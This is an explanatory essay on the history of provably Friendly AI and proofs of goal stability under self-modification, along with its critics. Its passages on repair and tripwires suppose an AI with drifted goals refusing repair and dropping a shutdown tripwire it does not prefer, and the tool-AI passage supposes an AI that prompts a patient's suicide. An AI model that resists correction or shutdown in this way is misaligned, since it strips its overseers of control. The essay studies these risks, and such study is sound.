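# Provably Friendly AI and the Search for Proofs of Goal Stability

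## What provably Friendly AI was meant to be

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an advanced artificial intelligence designed to have and keep goals that are good for humanity. Provably Friendly AI is a stricter ideal, an AI whose design allows a proof that it pursues such goals and will continue to pursue them after changing itself. Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, developed both ideas at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit he cofounded. The institute was publishing his work by June 2001 and took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

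The ideal grew out of a fear that an AI's goals would change as it rewrote itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine smart enough to make itself smarter would keep finding further improvements until it had far surpassed human intelligence. The machine that ended up with the power would then be many rewrites away from the one its programmers wrote, and if its goals had shifted along the way, their good intentions would no longer matter. Yudkowsky wanted a way to know, from the starting design, what the final machine would be trying to do.

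### The basic terms

Chess can illustrate most of the vocabulary. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, say 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. An agent with this function picks the move with the highest expected number, which is the sum over all outcomes of the outcome's probability times its number. If a chess program estimates that a move has a 60% chance of leading to a win, 20% to a draw and 20% to a loss, the move's expected number is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ + 0.2 × 0 = 0.7. The program would choose it over a move that guarantees a draw, which scores 0.5.

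*Self-modification* is when an AI rewrites its own code or builds another AI to replace it. For example, a chess program might rewrite its search routine to look two moves further ahead. The resulting system is called the *successor*. *Goal stability* means that each successor pursues the same goals as the system that made it. The chess program's goal would be lost if an error in the rewrite made the successor play to capture as many pawns as possible instead of playing to win, even if the new search routine worked better.

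A *formal proof* is a list of statements in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it. For example, if a = 2m and b = 2n, the rules of arithmetic give a + b = 2(m + n), so the sum of two even numbers is even. *Formal verification* is a machine-checked proof that a mathematical model of a system meets a *specification*, an exact written statement of the property to be established. Kaivola and Kohatsu's *Proof Engineering in the Large* describes doing this at Intel for the part of the Pentium 4 processor that divides and takes square roots. People guided a theorem-proving program through the large steps, and a fully automatic checker proved the low-level ones. The specification for a divider is at least easy to write, because the output must be the correct quotient, rounded by a stated rule.

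### How proof entered the idea

Proof had little place in Friendly AI at the start. Burden et al. (2023) judge that most thinking about human-level AI and its dangers was extremely speculative until the turn of the millennium. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was nearly book-length and more like a design. Its chapter headings include programmer affirmations, layered mistake detection, injunctions, "wisdom tournaments" and a hardware flight recorder. These are engineering safeguards, and no heading mentions proof. The closest it comes to proof is a passage on perfect software, which its designers could definitely know to be perfectly reliable, for reasons a non-programmer could follow. Yudkowsky labelled this a wish, and the software he imagined also has twenty lines of code and a telepathic user interface.

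The 2001 text contributed a constraint that later made proof look attractive. Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, since it would fail once the AI became smarter or corrected the belief. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody can restrain the AI by force. If neither the AI's limitations nor force can be relied on, safety has to come from the AI's own goals, and those goals have to last.

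Three years later Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, divided the work into three parts:

- keeping a well-specified "abstract invariant" in a goal system that modifies itself;
- choosing something good for the AI to do;
- designing a framework for an invariant that does not automatically wipe out the human species.

An invariant is a property that stays true through every step of a process. If a bank's program only ever moves money from one account to another, the total is an invariant, and proving this only requires showing that a single transfer does not change the total. For the AI, the steps are rewrites and the property to preserve is the goal.

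Yudkowsky ranked these parts by difficulty, in an order that looks odd today. He called keeping the invariant "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", in parentheses, and placed choosing something good to do about midway in difficulty. He thought the hardest part was finding an invariant that does not kill everyone, because the property programmers write down may differ badly from the one they have in mind. An AI whose invariant is a reward button, which users press when pleased, may fill the solar system with ever larger stored numbers that stand for total reward. If an AI is trained to make humans smile, a solar system full of tiny smiley faces may meet its goal just as well.

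The same document lists ways to wipe out humanity, which Yudkowsky considered easier than building Friendly AI. In one, an AI improves itself by deduction, with near certainty at every step, and so preserves its invariant perfectly, but its makers don't understand enough to choose an invariant that does what they think it does. So by Yudkowsky's account, completely solving goal stability and nothing else would be a way to cause human extinction.

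The document takes its title from his answer to what the AI should do. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so there is a clear sense in which Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI work out, in the same sense, what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. Keeping the AI's goals stable would then mean preserving a procedure for finding out what people would want, rather than a fixed list of current values. The procedure could even rewrite or replace itself if people would wish it to. A property that allows this is much harder to write down than a bank's total.

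Yudkowsky (2006) brought machine-checked proof into the discussion of Friendly AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted for a volume that Oxford University Press published in 2008. He was answering people who called Friendly AI impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its source code and so break any constraint. He replied that being able to change one's motives is different from wanting to, just as he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder. This still left the risk of error, since an AI might intend to keep its goals but make a mistake in rewriting its code.

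Yudkowsky took chip design as his model. Engineers can't patch a chip after it is sold, so they prove in advance that a design with 155 million transistors is correct. A person chooses the next intermediate claim, a complex program generates a formal proof of it, and a simple program checks every step. The checker is as reliable over ten billion steps as over ten, while a person reading a proof that long would miss an error somewhere. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI could play both roles, inventing large designs as a human mathematician does and verifying them as a machine does. He called this "one way a true AI might remain knowably stable in its goals". He said the chapter would not explore the idea in detail and pointed readers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work for a related notion.

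By the end of 2008, Yudkowsky was stating his views more firmly. He had been debating the economist Robin Hanson online about how fast an AI could improve itself, and the two later collected the exchange as a book. One of his last posts in the debate, *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), lists his positions without arguing for them. It says that a Friendly AI never makes a change that might alter its values, and that the techniques guaranteeing this are strong enough to survive a billion self-modifications in a row. By default, he expected researchers with shallow insight to build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its values would drift until it became smart enough for guaranteed self-improvement, "at which point its values freeze (forever)". On his account, the AI has guaranteed self-improvement in both cases, and the difference is which values it has by then.

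The institute's own summary came two years later, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) defined Friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". They listed architectures that keep their goals while modifying themselves as a research topic for theoretical computer scientists, but could cite only toy systems. One was Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program whose improvements to itself are provably optimal, given certain assumptions. The part that had been relatively straightforward in 2004 was now an open research programme, which MIRI pursued well into the 2010s before changing strategy.

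### What the proof would state

The most exact wording comes from an email-length remark of Yudkowsky's that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel preserved. Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, quotes him as wanting to prove roughly that the AI will try to maximize a certain goal function, given its beliefs, and that it will provably preserve "this entire property (including this clause)" as it modifies itself. Written out a little more fully, with U for the goal function, an AI called A has property P when two things hold:

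1. A chooses the actions that make the expected value of U highest, judged by A's own beliefs.
2. A creates a successor B only if B also has property P.

The bracketed clause makes the second condition refer to P itself. If the designers prove that their first machine has P, then any successor it builds has P, and so does every later successor. If the condition required only that the successor share U, the guarantee would end after one generation, because the successor would have the right goal but could still build a careless machine of its own. The word "provably" adds that the AI does much of this work. The designers prove that the first machine has P, and each machine then has to prove the same about its successor.

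Property P deliberately does not require U to be good, A's beliefs to be true, or A's plans to succeed. For example, an AI whose U counts healthy people might wrongly believe that a drug is safe and hand it out. People would fall ill, but the AI would have property P throughout.

Yudkowsky and colleagues explained the restriction with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Nobody could have established by inspecting Deep Blue that it would win, since that also depended on Kasparov. But an inspection might have shown that it searched for winning positions and not for losing ones. Outcomes depend on events in the world that can't all be foreseen, but the search runs on a computer chip, which is almost perfectly deterministic. A strong guarantee therefore looked possible for what happens on the chip, including how the agent rewrites itself. They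 also thought that outcomes needed the guarantee less. An agent whose tactic fails can update its picture of the world and try again, but it has to get through a long series of rewrites without a single catastrophic one.

The hope was to find one AI design that could be proved Friendly and build it, not to certify the motives of an arbitrary AI. Yudkowsky accepted the standard result from computability theory that no general method can tell what an arbitrary program computes, even for something as simple as multiplication. Engineers can still build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can vouch that a particular bridge will carry 30 tons without a theory of all possible structures.

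### The phrase and its critics

The words "provably Friendly" claim more than a proof of P would show, partly because "Friendly" had two meanings. In 2001 Yudkowsky used it for external behaviours, meaning actions that benefit humans and do not harm them. The institute's web page, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Work harder on tabooing “Friendly AI”*, kept that sense and described a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. The 2006 chapter and the 2010 summary define the term by motivations. A proof of P, with a well-chosen U, could show that an AI is Friendly in the 2010 sense but not in the 2001 sense, because beneficial action also takes true beliefs and some luck. The LessWrong post asks a colleague which sense he had in mind and includes "provably friendly" among the candidates.

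Goertzel, who had warmly praised the 2001 text when it came out, credited the phrase "provably Friendly AI" to Yudkowsky but declined to use it. He objected that preserving a goal has nothing to do with which goal it is. He preferred to call a system that preserves its goals "steadfast", and he treated the content of those goals as a separate problem. He seems right that an AI devoted to covering the planet in paperclips could have property P as securely as a benevolent one, and by his account Yudkowsky knew this too.

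Goertzel also expected steadfastness to be fairly easy to prove if one gives up unlimited self-modification. He sketched a system in which a fixed core program searches for better operating programs, a predictor estimates where each would lead, and a goal evaluator outside the system scores the results. His title comes from a friend who compared the evaluator to a traditional Chinese parent who keeps nagging the child about its original goals. Goertzel conjectured that if the goal includes keeping this arrangement, one can prove that the system will keep it, provided that the evaluator does its job and nobody tampers with the hardware. He worked out part of a proof but did not finish it before posting the idea. He admitted that the result depends mostly on the first condition. Something has to set the evaluator's goals, and he thought the really hard problem was building an evaluator whose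 advice stays good while the world changes. His view of which parts were harder was close to Yudkowsky's in 2004.

MIRI came to warn against reading too much into the word "proof". Its paper *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) states this position in its title and opens with an example from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his system only if the attacker could also factor a certain large number. Factoring large numbers is hard, so people called the system "provably secure". But the proof doesn't show that factoring is hard, and it doesn't cover an attacker who steals the key. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post about MIRI's work on self-modifying agents, uses the more modest term "something-like-proof" and disclaims any "absolute safety-feeling". The stated aim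 is that no single self-modification should add a significant risk of catastrophe.

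## The case for requiring proof

The argument for proof starts from how often a self-improving AI might rewrite itself, which Yudkowsky once put at a billion times. If each rewrite carries its own small risk of corrupting the AI's goals, corruption becomes nearly certain over enough rewrites. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls such a risk "conditionally independent", meaning that each rewrite adds a new chance of failure even if every earlier one went well.

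### How small risks add up

Suppose each change independently has probability p of corrupting the goals, and nothing repairs them afterwards. The probability that the goals are still intact after n changes is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this probability.

| Risk per change | After 1,000 changes | After 10,000 changes | After a billion changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | effectively zero |
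| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 99% | effectively zero |
| 1 in 100 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99% |

A designer who is 99.9% sure that each change preserves an AI's goals, which is good by most engineering standards, would probably lose those goals within the first 1,000 changes. A 99% chance of preserving them over 10,000 changes requires a risk of no more than about one in a million per change, and this limit shrinks in proportion as the number of changes grows.

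These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each change carries an independent risk. Suppose instead that the only danger is a possible flaw in the method the AI uses to check its changes, and that there is a 0.1% chance the flaw exists. If it doesn't, every change is safe, so the goals have at least a 99.9% chance of surviving whether the AI makes ten changes or a billion. Proof was supposed to put the AI in this second situation. In a 2005 mailing-list comment, which Luke Muehlhauser quoted in his 2013 essay on proofs for MIRI, Yudkowsky wrote that the critical property of proof is that extra steps add no extra risk if the axioms are consistent: "There are no independent sources of failure." He did not consider certainty the critical property, because the axioms might be inconsistent for all anyone knows.

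The risk may also fall from one change to the next. Let hₖ be the risk that the k-th change alters the goals, given that all earlier changes preserved them. The chance that the goals survive n changes is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), whether or not the failures are independent. If the risk starts at 0.1% and halves with each change, because each successor is better at checking its work, the total risk never exceeds 0.2%. Even if the risk falls much more slowly, as 0.1%/k, the goals have about a 98% chance of surviving a billion changes. The argument for requiring proof therefore depends on the risk per change staying roughly level when the AI works without proof. The arithmetic can't show whether it would, but it might, because although a smarter AI may make fewer mistakes, it also makes bigger changes to a more complicated program.

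Repair would also change the result. If each change has a 0.1% chance of corrupting intact goals and a 10% chance of restoring corrupted ones, the goals are intact about 99% of the time in the long run. However, an AI whose goals have changed would judge a proposed repair by its new goals, and would usually have reason to refuse it. Someone would then have to force the repair on it, and since 2001 Yudkowsky had thought it prudent to assume that nobody could. Repair looks more plausible for errors that leave the AI wanting its original goals.

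Another mathematical way to stop risks from adding up, besides proof, is to give each version of the AI a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means that its goals are lost for good. If no change ever lowers the expected score, an AI that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never reaching 0, however many changes it makes. This is because the average score stays at 0.99 or higher and no score can exceed 1, so at most 1% of the possible histories can end at 0. Statisticians call this kind of process a submartingale. But someone would have to find a score that tracks the AI's goals and show that changes don't lower it on average, which might itself take something close to a proof.

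### Why proof looked like the right tool

*Tiling Agents* rejects testing, the obvious alternative to proof, for any change that could cause a catastrophe, such as an edit to the code that represents or interprets the goals. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, relies on testing because it makes many variants of a program and keeps those that do best on average on a set of test problems.

One difficulty with testing is the number of trials it requires. If n trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a way of making changes corrupts the goals less than once in a million times would therefore require examining about 3 million changes without finding a failure. For a rate of one in 100 billion, it would require about 300 billion. The trials also have to resemble the situations the AI will meet later. For example, an edit might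 make a chess program play to lose only in games longer than 200 moves, and a tester who ran only shorter games would not detect the problem.

Intel had this problem in 1994, when it admitted that its Pentium chip sometimes gave wrong answers in division. It took a $475 million write-off. Intel put the error rate at about one in nine billion random divisions, so a billion random tests would have had roughly a 90% chance of missing the bug. A proof covers every case, including those no one has tested, just as the short proof about even numbers covers every pair.

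Hunt's *Hardware Verification & Big Theorems* describes a proof for a whole processor model, the FM9801. The specification, about 900 lines long, describes a simple machine that executes one instruction at a time. The implementation, at 3,300 lines, describes a more complicated machine that works on several instructions at once and guesses which will come next. Jun Sawada used a theorem-proving program to show that the two always compute the same results. An AI would need a similar proof when it replaces a simple part of itself with a faster, more complicated one.

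Engineers could prove parts of a commercial chip correct, or all of a modest design. The Pentium 4 proof covered division and square roots, and the FM9801 model is small. The precedent is therefore narrower than Yudkowsky (2006) suggested when he wrote of proving whole chips correct.

Yudkowsky's case also relied on the rewriting taking place in a nearly deterministic setting. *Tiling Agents* concedes that its logic represents most real environments poorly, but makes an exception for the inside of a computer chip. It also limits the claim to the early stages of self-modification, when the changes happen on the chip.

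Another reason to require proof is that the successor may be smarter than the AI that builds it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) restates the Vingean principle, a requirement from MIRI's 2013 work that an account of trust between an AI and its successor must allow for an AI that can't predict what the successor will do. Such an AI can't approve the successor's future actions one by one, so it has to reason from the successor's design, as it would in a proof.

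Finding proofs is much harder than checking them, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. In 2005 Yudkowsky said that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe. He hoped that the AI could guide the search in place of a human mathematician. He acknowledged that this was a lot to ask, but he was already trying to design an AI.

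A small version of the scheme now exists. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes programs that may modify themselves only if each change comes with a proof that a small, trusted checker accepts. A person or a large language model, the AI behind chatbots, can propose changes, and the proposer doesn't need to be trustworthy. In the paper's main example, the program being changed is an interpreter, which runs other programs. One proposal lets a number placed in front of other numbers multiply them, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The checker accepts it because the proof shows that the new interpreter extends the old one without altering what already worked, so 1 + 2 is still 3. It rejects a proposal to double every numerical result, since no such proof exists. Every accepted change meets the same condition, so the guarantee holds after any number of changes. The rules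 for accepting changes can also change, but only if another checker one level up approves.

Amin's example shows that checked changes can accumulate without adding risk at each step. It is still far from Friendly AI, because "old programs give the same answers" is much easier to write down than "the successor has the same goals".

### The chess analogy

Much of MIRI's work on self-modification studied imaginary agents with unlimited computing power, and readers reasonably asked what these had to do with real machines. Yudkowsky answered with a chess analogy. A program with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by following every possible game to its end. It would mark each final position as a win, a draw or a loss, then work backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move. Knowing how to write this program isn't nearly enough to build Deep Blue, which had to choose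 its moves in minutes. But someone who couldn't write it even in principle would be confused about the rules of chess or about what a chess program computes, and couldn't build a practical one.

*Tiling Agents* makes the same claim about self-modifying AI, that if researchers can't say how an agent with unlimited computing power should approve its successors, they must be very far from building a limited one that keeps its goals. The 2013 paper behind the post gave this claim some support, because the most straightforward design ran into a logical obstacle that more computing power would not remove.

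Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't be certain the analogy holds. One reason for doubt is that chess has fixed rules that define perfect play, while nobody had agreed on the right idealized model of a self-improving AI. A commenter on the post suggested that one could just as well model it as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own scoring of positions by seeing which scores lead to wins, and thought any single model was very unlikely to matter for real AI. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a paper on an economy that builds another economy while keeping the basic values behind its prices fixed. He thought a formal model is useful even when it is wrong, because people can then say exactly what it fails to do.

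This seems a fair defence of doing the research, but weaker support for requiring proof in a finished AI. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with a limited search and approximate scores for positions, and nobody proved that its moves were the best. The analogy suggests that designers should understand the ideal solution, but a practical machine may still work by other means.

### What a proof leaves open

In 2013, Yudkowsky disclaimed any "chimera of absolute safety-feeling". He proposed something like mathematical reasoning only for certain kinds of self-modification, at some stages of an AI's development. Even in those cases, a proof protects against accumulating risk only if its axioms are true.

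In his essay, Muehlhauser argues that nobody can build a "provably friendly" AI in the strongest sense, because the specification may leave out something that matters and the proof may contain a mistake. He takes his examples from cryptography. Soon after Rabin published an encryption system with a proof of its security, the cryptographer Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's theorem was still true, but its assumptions didn't include that trick. Other attackers have used the error messages a system returns after a failed attempt, or measured the computer's power use.

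As an example of a mistake in the proof itself, Muehlhauser cites a 2007 digital signature scheme whose designers published a four-page proof of its security. The proof contained an error that nobody had noticed, and two years later another team showed that the scheme was easy to break. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern concludes that the record of errors in proofs limits how confident anyone should be in a result that rests on a proof. Machine checking removes most such errors, but the checker may have bugs, and it can't establish that the specification is the right one.

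All the changes share most of these faults, so the faults don't bring back the accumulating risk. If the specification has a 1% chance of being wrong, the AI runs that risk once, not at every rewrite. But if it is wrong, every later generation inherits it unchanged. The risk would start to accumulate again if the AI kept needing new assumptions. Each move to a new kind of chip, for example, would need a new mathematical model of the hardware, and each model could be wrong in its own way.

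Hardware faults can be independent. Demski and colleagues set the hardware aside on the condition that it runs the software faithfully, and a stray change to one bit of memory breaks that condition. How often this happens has to be measured, and *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique of later proposals, argues more broadly that figures about real-world systems are estimates, not guarantees. If a random fault had a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling a change, about a thousand of a billion changes would be spoiled. But if three machines made every change separately and went by majority vote, two would have to fail together to spoil it. Provided their faults are independent, that happens about three times in a trillion changes, which is a 0.3% risk over the whole billion. Random hardware faults therefore look like a manageable engineering problem. A mistaken specification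 is worse, because all three machines would follow it.

Muehlhauser summed up MIRI's position as "If we prove it correct, it might work", and added that without a proof it definitely won't. His essay supports the first claim well. The second holds only if the risk per change stays constant, repair fails and every other way of controlling the risk falls short, and the essay doesn't argue for any of these conditions. He also didn't expect anyone to have to verify an entire AI. He mentions the possibility of an AI built in layers, where only the top layer, which controls the rest, is simple enough for proofs of correctness.

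## The case against, from outside critics

Since at least 2010, critics outside the institute had been disputing the claim that an AI without a proof is bound to fail. They doubted that the proof was possible, that the institute was preparing for the right kind of machine, that its work would be ready in time, and that people needed to do that work.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The institute had helped fund Goertzel's OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to handle most kinds of intellectual task), and for a while he held the title of director of research at the institute. In 2010 readers who shared the institute's views filled the comments on his blog with warnings that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone. He answered them in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*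 (2010).

The Scary Idea is that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. Goertzel had found no clear argument for it in the institute's writings, so he put one together himself from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon drift into something that has little respect for them.
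3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning that it improves itself enormously and people have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from a design that isn't provably Friendly will very likely produce an AGI that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises, but he found only the premise about random minds reasonably plausible. He considered human values fairly robust because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He expected progress towards any hard takeoff to be gradual, with an AGI first showing very obviously that it was as intelligent as a clever human. He had no strong view on how a takeoff would end if it began from an AGI that seemed friendly but came without a proof.

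He complained that the institute had shown extinction to be possible and then called it likely. That seems fair, but it matters less than he suggests. If a hard takeoff has a 50% chance and half of such takeoffs end in extinction, the risk is 25%. That would justify a lot of caution even though it isn't "highly likely".

He also doubted that a proof was feasible. Physicists might revise the laws that the proof assumes, or aliens might intervene once humans become intelligent enough. "Friendliness" may be too vague to turn into a precise goal. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable, and that a design that provably kept its goals would need an impractical amount of computing power. His own candidate for such a design, GOLEM, would need too much computing power to be practical.

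The objections about physics and aliens don't apply to Yudkowsky's version of the ideal, which didn't include guarantees about outcomes in the world. New physics wouldn't change what a working chip computes. Yudkowsky already agreed that the goal was hard to state. The objection about computing power was harder to answer, because the institute had published no practical design that could refute it.

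Goertzel wanted to build artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. People could then decide whether to go further or pause. He also considered the harm of waiting, since an AGI might cure diseases that kill people every day.

The replies he received were thin. In the LessWrong thread *Ben Goertzel*, one commenter objected that he had misread the premise about fragile values. The commenter said the main worry was that programmers would fail to implement roughly human values in the first place, not that those values would drift. The correction is good, but it makes the premise an argument about writing the specification, which a proof of goal stability does not help with.

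*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) returns to the missing argument. Goertzel said that a long-time institute staff member had promised him a rigorous case for the Scary Idea and never delivered it. Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, conceded the point, saying "I have the same complaint", and offered a recent paper on the basics. Goertzel mostly agreed with the paper, but pointed out that it didn't argue for the Scary Idea or for the viability of provably Friendly AI.

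### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published the critique *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in 2012. In the part that a LessWrong reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he imagines that the institute has built an AGI and has a formal argument that its utility function is Friendly, which 100 of the world's best-qualified people have checked. Even then, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome at over 90%.

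Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the number. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who feared that the proof would turn out to be wrong or would define safety wrongly, as still happens in cryptography after decades of work. Karnofsky added that the programmers might correctly state values that lead to catastrophe, or that the AGI's model of the world might have a flaw that shows only after the AGI has changed its surroundings. Mostly he distrusted any complex plan that gets no feedback along the way.

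Readers replied that not trying to build a Friendly AI would be worse, because an unfriendly one would then be almost certain. They thereby accepted most of Karnofsky's estimate and disputed only whether there was a better option. Karnofsky thought there was, and described it in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

Karnofsky's example of a *tool* was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to the user, who can take it or ask for another. A tool and an *agent* both begin by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky believed that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and so could have the program display its result instead of acting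 on it. He argued that a tool has no reason to deceive its user, because neither its calculation nor its display includes an instruction to maximize anything in the world. A sufficiently intelligent tool might even help researchers so much with Friendly AI that it would make all earlier work pointless.

He didn't change his mind because of self-improvement. He thought a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and then stop, leaving a better tool. He also expected the relevant kind of self-improvement to become possible at the same time as strong AGI or later, so people would already have a powerful tool by then.

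In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argued that the step of displaying results to people hides the difficulty. Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason would be a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that cures cancer, nobody can check by hand that the protein will fold as predicted. The tool therefore has to select what to show people, which requires some measure of a good explanation. Yudkowsky used another reader's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

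He also denied that tools are the natural form of software. Computers reallocate memory, and trading programs place orders, without human approval because getting it is often not worth the effort.

This is a good answer to the idea that a tool would need no safety theory, but it doesn't show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress in specifying what is gained when a human approves a plan. He also granted that an AI that doesn't modify itself would avoid the problems of self-modification, though he called these only one dimension of the work and thought such an AI unlikely to surpass humans. He may be right about Friendly AI as a whole, but this is a large concession for proofs of goal stability, because self-modification was the reason for wanting them.

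Muehlhauser, commenting on the original critique, said that each of Karnofsky's objections was either correct, or wrong but not yet answered in clear writing. He put the tool argument in the second group.

When MIRI published its formal work on self-modifying agents in 2013, Jonah Sinick argued that its model was one of very many possible ones, so results about it were unlikely to apply to the AI that people would build. Yudkowsky defended the use of imperfect models, but his defence doesn't make this particular model more likely to resemble that AI.

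### A safeguard that is ready in time

Kaj Sotala and a co-author argued in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013) that the institute was planning to perfect a theory and then build a safe AGI before anyone else built an unsafe one. They said it led on theory because almost nobody else was working on it, but had no such lead in building AGI. They argued that a team willing to use messy methods that merely seemed to work would beat a team that waited for a proof.

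Some critics compared a 10% chance of proving an AI completely safe with a 40% chance of building a safeguard that works 40% of the time. The proof gives a 10% chance of safety and the safeguard gives 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so the proof would be the better choice only if the safeguard worked less than 25% of the time. The critics accepted that pursuing a proof could be right despite long odds if a hard takeoff was certain to follow soon after the first AGI, but they saw no grounds for such certainty. They also pointed out that programmers would have to make compromises when turning the theory into a working machine, which would then need ordinary safeguards anyway. The critics therefore wanted people to work on both proofs and safeguards.

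Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the true figure for such safeguards was close to zero, because small risks add up over many self-modifications. He argued that people content with a 40% solution would never examine the problem closely enough to notice this. If he was right, the comparison was between 10% and almost nothing. Both sides compared the plans in the same way and disagreed only about the figure for the safeguards, which neither could measure.

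One commenter suggested layers of protection, such as a tripwire that shuts the AI down when it does something suspicious. Yudkowsky accepted tripwires as a fallback, but said an AI that rewrites itself would keep its tripwire only if its goals made it prefer being stopped and examined to carrying on. Nobody knew how to write such goals. Another commenter thought a superhuman AI would find one flaw that defeated every layer at once. Without such a flaw, a second layer would help even if each layer was unreliable.

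### Leaving the problem to the AI

Paul Christiano was less of an outsider. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) mentions his work on the mathematics of logic and probability that came out of a MIRI workshop. In essays from about 2014 and 2015, he argued that people could leave the problem of stable self-improvement to the first AI system if it was competent and aligned, meaning that it tried to do what its makers wanted.

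Such an AI would have the same reason as its makers to want a trustworthy successor. If it were at least as good as they were at designing AI, it would also be in a better position to work out how to build one. It could postpone a rewrite it didn't understand, or ask about it. On this view, people should concentrate on getting the first system right, because the AI could find for itself any theory of self-improvement that they worked out.

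In 2012, Yudkowsky had considered a more ambitious version of this idea, an AI that could solve philosophical problems for its makers. He said that making one was as hard as making a Friendly AI, since anyone who had one could simply ask it which AI to build, but he didn't call it impossible. Christiano's condition looks easier to meet, since his AI needs only to be as careful and skilled as the people who would otherwise do the work. Each handover would still carry some risk, even if the risk shrank over time, and the plan could fail if an AI became good at rewriting itself before it became good at judging the results. Competition could also cause trouble. A commenter in the thread on Goertzel's essay described a tradeoff between speed and safety at every stage, because verifying a successor takes time. Whether to delegate therefore depends on the order in which an AI's abilities develop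 and on how much of a hurry it is in, and the theory of self-modification doesn't resolve either question.

### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Daniel Dewey published his view of MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" research. He led the work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI a grant. The research covered more than goal stability. MIRI sought a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason and make decisions, including how it should reason about systems more powerful than itself.

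After spending more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the research, he and his colleagues fell back on a simple one. They argued that people may be unable to intervene once an advanced AI is capable enough, and that designers who lack a satisfying account of how the AI should reason will make many mistakes. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic, so designers need that account first.

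Dewey put about a 20% chance on this research significantly helping people to build aligned AI, supposing that it matured and that little other alignment research took place. Allowing for other research brought the figure down to about 10%. He gave three main reasons:

- He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone to design or repair an AI system. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, had at most inspired a few researchers.
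- Few AI researchers supported the work, and outside reviewers of MIRI's papers saw little potential in it for reducing risk.
- He thought that training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was more promising, with a confidence of perhaps 75%.

The last reason drew heavily on Christiano's view that an AI needs only a rough grasp of what people want. He argued that even an AI with a vague understanding would know not to kill the user, and that one that is nearly right will ask questions and let people correct it. This contradicts the premise that human values are fragile.

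Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called Dewey's version of the case decent but changed the step about minor mistakes. He thought small early errors could make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to an early 1970s choice about how the C programming language stores text, which still causes security holes. He didn't expect an AGI's code to need a literal proof of safety before it was worth running. He answered the complaint about axioms by saying that basic theory, such as Bayes's work on probability, had already proved useful in AI.

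Dewey and Soares weighed the same considerations differently. Dewey said that a successful use of such axioms on a present-day AI system would be most likely to change his mind. He also thought MIRI's view had more than a 1% chance of being right, and he favoured supporting the research at about its existing size.

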